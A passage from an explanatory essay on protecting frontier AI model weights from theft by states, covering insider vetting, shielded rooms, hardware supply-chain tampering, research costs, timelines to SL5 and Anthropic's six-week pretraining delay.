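The draft also assumes that screening will miss someone. Any operation on the weights needs two authorised people, at least one of them a custodian. A laboratory can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of recruiting any given custodian:

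| Custodians | Chance that the state recruits at least one | Chance that it recruits at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |

The second column shows the risk if one custodian can act alone, and the third shows the risk if it takes two. Having fewer custodians helps about as much as the two-person rule. The table assumes that each recruitment is independent, which is too optimistic, because a state that has recruited one custodian can ask that person which colleagues need money. But the two recruits also have to be paired with each other, and a laboratory can make that less likely by changing the pairs.

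Custodians work in "Red Zones", rooms built to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive secrets. The rooms are soundproof and shielded against radio signals, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Phones, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors, and guards must answer an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or 15 if it is locked away. The shielded racks inside cut the power of escaping radio signals by a further factor of 10 billion.

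Two custodians must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and they escort everyone else. Staffing one room this way takes 336 person-hours a week, or about nine full-time jobs. A large laboratory can easily afford the wages, but each of the nine is another person a state could try to recruit. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) instead design a site that needs hardly any people in it. To do this, they accept fixed software, no network connection, restricted deliveries and a service that may be slow or intermittent.

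### What a company cannot find out

A private company can check applicants only through sources the law allows, such as court records and former employers, and can't search an intelligence agency's files for their names. Lying on the government's SF-86 form is a federal crime, but an applicant who lies on a company's copy usually risks only losing the job. The company also can't simply get its staff government clearances. According to RAND, an applicant needs a government agency as a sponsor and an official reason to see classified information. Guarding a company's model is not in itself such a reason.

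Thiergart and colleagues therefore doubt that private vetting can be good enough against a leading state. American nuclear plants are an example of something in between, since private companies run them under federal rules that require screening of staff with access to sensitive areas. Nevo cites these rules as a precedent for AI and wants government agencies to develop the screening process, with exceptions to employment law where necessary. According to a Just Security article on vetting foreign AI talent, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help that agencies can offer willing AI companies.

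In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, recalls that Chinese hackers stole 22 million personnel records from the US government. The SF-86, the government's vetting form, asks about debts, past relationships and foreign friends, so a spy could use a stolen form to put pressure on the person who completed it. A laboratory that collected its own version of the SF-86 would create a similar target, on systems that reviewers place at or just below SL3. It would do better to keep the forms offline or have someone else hold them.

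Privacy law also limits closer monitoring of staff. California gives employees rights over data their employer collects and regulates background checks, and Illinois restricts the collection of fingerprints and face scans. Thiergart and colleagues list both states' laws as an open problem, which is awkward because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Monitoring who talks to whom could also expose an employee who reports a safety problem to a regulator or a journalist. A laboratory could reduce both problems by monitoring only its sensitive systems and not its staff's private lives, but it might then miss a spy who is careful at work.

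The draft does not settle how to screen people who aren't US citizens, whose records a foreign government may hold. Just Security cites a report that US officials considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, until the industry objected. A ban would be simple to enforce, but the laboratories would lose many researchers and still face risks from American employees, such as those with gambling debts.

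### Parts that arrive already altered

Suppliers are often easier to break into than their customers. According to Ladish, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property in the F-35 fighter, and Chinese hackers still stole many of the plans. They broke into some of the less secure contractors and used that access to reach others.

A server passes through a chip factory, an assembly plant, warehouses and an installer's van before it reaches a laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other defence. They ask laboratories to keep an inventory of suppliers, assess each one continuously and write security terms into contracts that also bind subcontractors. Laboratories would also inspect critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before using them, and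 test a sample of AI chips to check that features such as memory isolation work as the maker promised.

Inspecting a random sample of chips is a good way to find a fault that every chip shares, but a poor way to find a few altered ones. If a state tampers with 5 chips in a delivery of 10,000 and a laboratory inspects 100 at random, the laboratory has about a 5% chance of picking at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, it would have to inspect about 4,500. It would also have to recognise the alteration, which may be a tiny change among billions of transistors.

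A laboratory can buy the encryption devices that link its sites from two makers and connect them in series, so that a backdoor in one maker's device isn't enough to expose the data. It can't easily do this with AI chips, because only a few companies make them. The US government runs a programme of vetted chip factories, but private companies can't use it unless they work on a government contract.

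SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* summarises a report by Lava Labs, which ranks tampering with hardware and its built-in software as the most severe risk to AI data centres and supply-chain compromise as the fifth. Shortages make security worse, because builders who can't get the chips they want sometimes settle for others that isolate customers less well. Nevo suggests that the government map the whole supply chain, including shipping routes, and consider keeping a reserve of critical components, similar to the national oil reserve. Unlike oil, AI chips go out of date within a few years, so the reserve would need constant replacement.

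### What slows research

The ban on interactive coding inside the weight enclaves may be the draft's hardest rule for researchers. Someone who studies a model usually runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and changes a line. In the enclave, each version has to pass testing and be signed before it runs. If that takes a day, ten small changes take two working weeks instead of an afternoon.

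This rule doesn't apply to experiments outside the enclaves, but training, fine-tuning and studying a model's internal workings all require the weights. Some of the research most hindered would therefore be safety research, because people study those workings partly to find out whether they can trust the model. Faster review would help, perhaps with AI doing much of it, as long as hostile code can't fool the reviewer.

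The single-site rule for enclaves could cost even more, since it may rule out training across several sites. The interlocking doors, the alarms and even the guards are cheap by comparison. They are expensive mainly when a company has to rebuild an existing data centre to fit them, which is a reason to decide on them before construction.

Nobody has published a careful estimate of the total cost. Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said the figure wasn't well calibrated. Spending on chips has since grown far more than the price of shielded walls, so the share is probably lower now, unless slower research is counted as an expense. Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars.

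### Who should pay

A company may turn down protection that would save the world more than it costs. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion, and the company could lower the chance of theft from 50% to 20% by spending $3 billion. This would reduce the company's own expected loss by 0.3 × $2 billion, or $600 million, which is less than it would spend, so it declines. Counting everyone's losses, the reduction is 0.3 × $20 billion, or $6 billion, twice the cost.

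Spending $3 billion on security is harder to justify when a company has rivals. If two companies hold equally good models and neither pays, a thief has a 75% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). The chance falls to 60% if one company pays and 36% if both do. The first company's spending lowers the risk by 15 percentage points and the second's by 24, so a company that acts alone gets a worse deal for the public as well as for itself.

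Anthropic's chief executive is more hopeful about competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that recruits choose employers partly for their responsible practices, and that rival companies copy a practice once they lose candidates for lacking it. This "Race to the Top" could work for practices that recruits can see, but it suits security poorly, because companies have good reasons to hide the details and applicants can't tell a laboratory at SL3 from one that falls short of it.

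Nevo proposes that the government build and own the full-scale facilities and run them jointly with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Smaller pilot sites would come first. They would only run models that had already been trained, and could protect a model whose importance became clear after training. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance.

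Ladish supports a partnership but objects to leaving the job to the government for several reasons. Hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI too. The best defensive engineers mostly work for technology companies, which pay far more than a government can, and bureaucracy slows difficult technical work. Ladish also worries about a government having exclusive control over one of the most powerful technologies ever made. Using fewer sites would give attackers fewer ways in, but a single shared site would be a more valuable target. Taxpayers might also object that companies able to spend billions on chips can pay for their own security.

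Public money makes most sense for what companies can't buy. Only a government can check an applicant against intelligence files, release classified anti-tamper technology, or test a laboratory's security with the methods a foreign state would use, some of which are illegal for anyone else. The kind of binding rule Neuberger wants could replace a subsidy for buildings and staff, but it would apply only within one country, and companies would pass some of the cost on to their customers.

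### Two calendars

The laboratories' own forecasts for automated research run close to the dates for SL5, and may well run ahead of them.

| Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|
| AI builds its successor without human help (Amodei, January 2026: perhaps one to two years away) | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Automated researchers at OpenAI | By 2028 |
| SL5 within reach, on the Task Force's aim of May 2025 | By May 2028 |
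| SL5 within reach, on its aim of March 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| SL5 research finished, on a five-year estimate from early 2024 | Early 2029 |
| Tamper resistance for AI chips, if work began in July 2026 | January 2028 to July 2030 |

The Task Force gave its original aim, SL5 within three years, in a talk called *Security* (2025). The five-year figure comes from Ladish, who was describing an interim version of RAND's 2024 report and hoped the figure was too high. On these dates, SL5 could arrive anywhere from a year before automated research to three years after it. The Institute for Security and Technology predicts that SL5 will come after automated research, which fits most of that range.

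Chips are the hardest part to speed up. A chipmaker has to design in security features before it sends the final plans to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that a customer can't influence the design afterwards. A laboratory that wants chips with these features in 2029 has to negotiate now, probably before it knows how much security its models will need.

The plan to switch SL5 on within six months has a similar drawback. The shielded rooms, vetted custodians and special chips have to exist already, so the laboratory pays for most of the protection even if it never uses it. It also has to decide six months before it needs the protection. If it discovers only after training that a model can automate research, the model's weights will already be on ordinary machines.

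One way to gain time for security work is to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. One reason the signatories give is that this would allow time to develop security measures.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model weights and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and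 called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also made its models harder to steal. Anthropic will judge its own progress, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the six-week release delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

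One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since a company that had just finished pretraining one set of models might need its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) found the delay disclosed in the prospectus for the company's share sale, 11 days before Amodei's essay, with protection against weight theft given as the reason. The prospectus is better evidence that the delay was real, because investors can sue over false statements in it. It doesn't show how much the delay cost, because the company may have had other uses for the chips.

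The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay does little to slow AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the group's estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group considers that figure slightly too low. Research continues during the pause, so Anthropic can start the later run with better methods. The group expects a longer delay from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before each new model helps with research on the next. If Anthropic kept that up, the group expects it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

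A delay can be worthwhile for security without slowing AI, provided the new defences are working before the new weights exist. Six weeks is enough to close unneeded accounts, delete spare copies of the weights and tighten the rules on who can access the rest, but it is about a quarter of the time that the Task Force allows for switching on defences a laboratory has already built. Investors did not punish the company for the delay. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption were also circulating.
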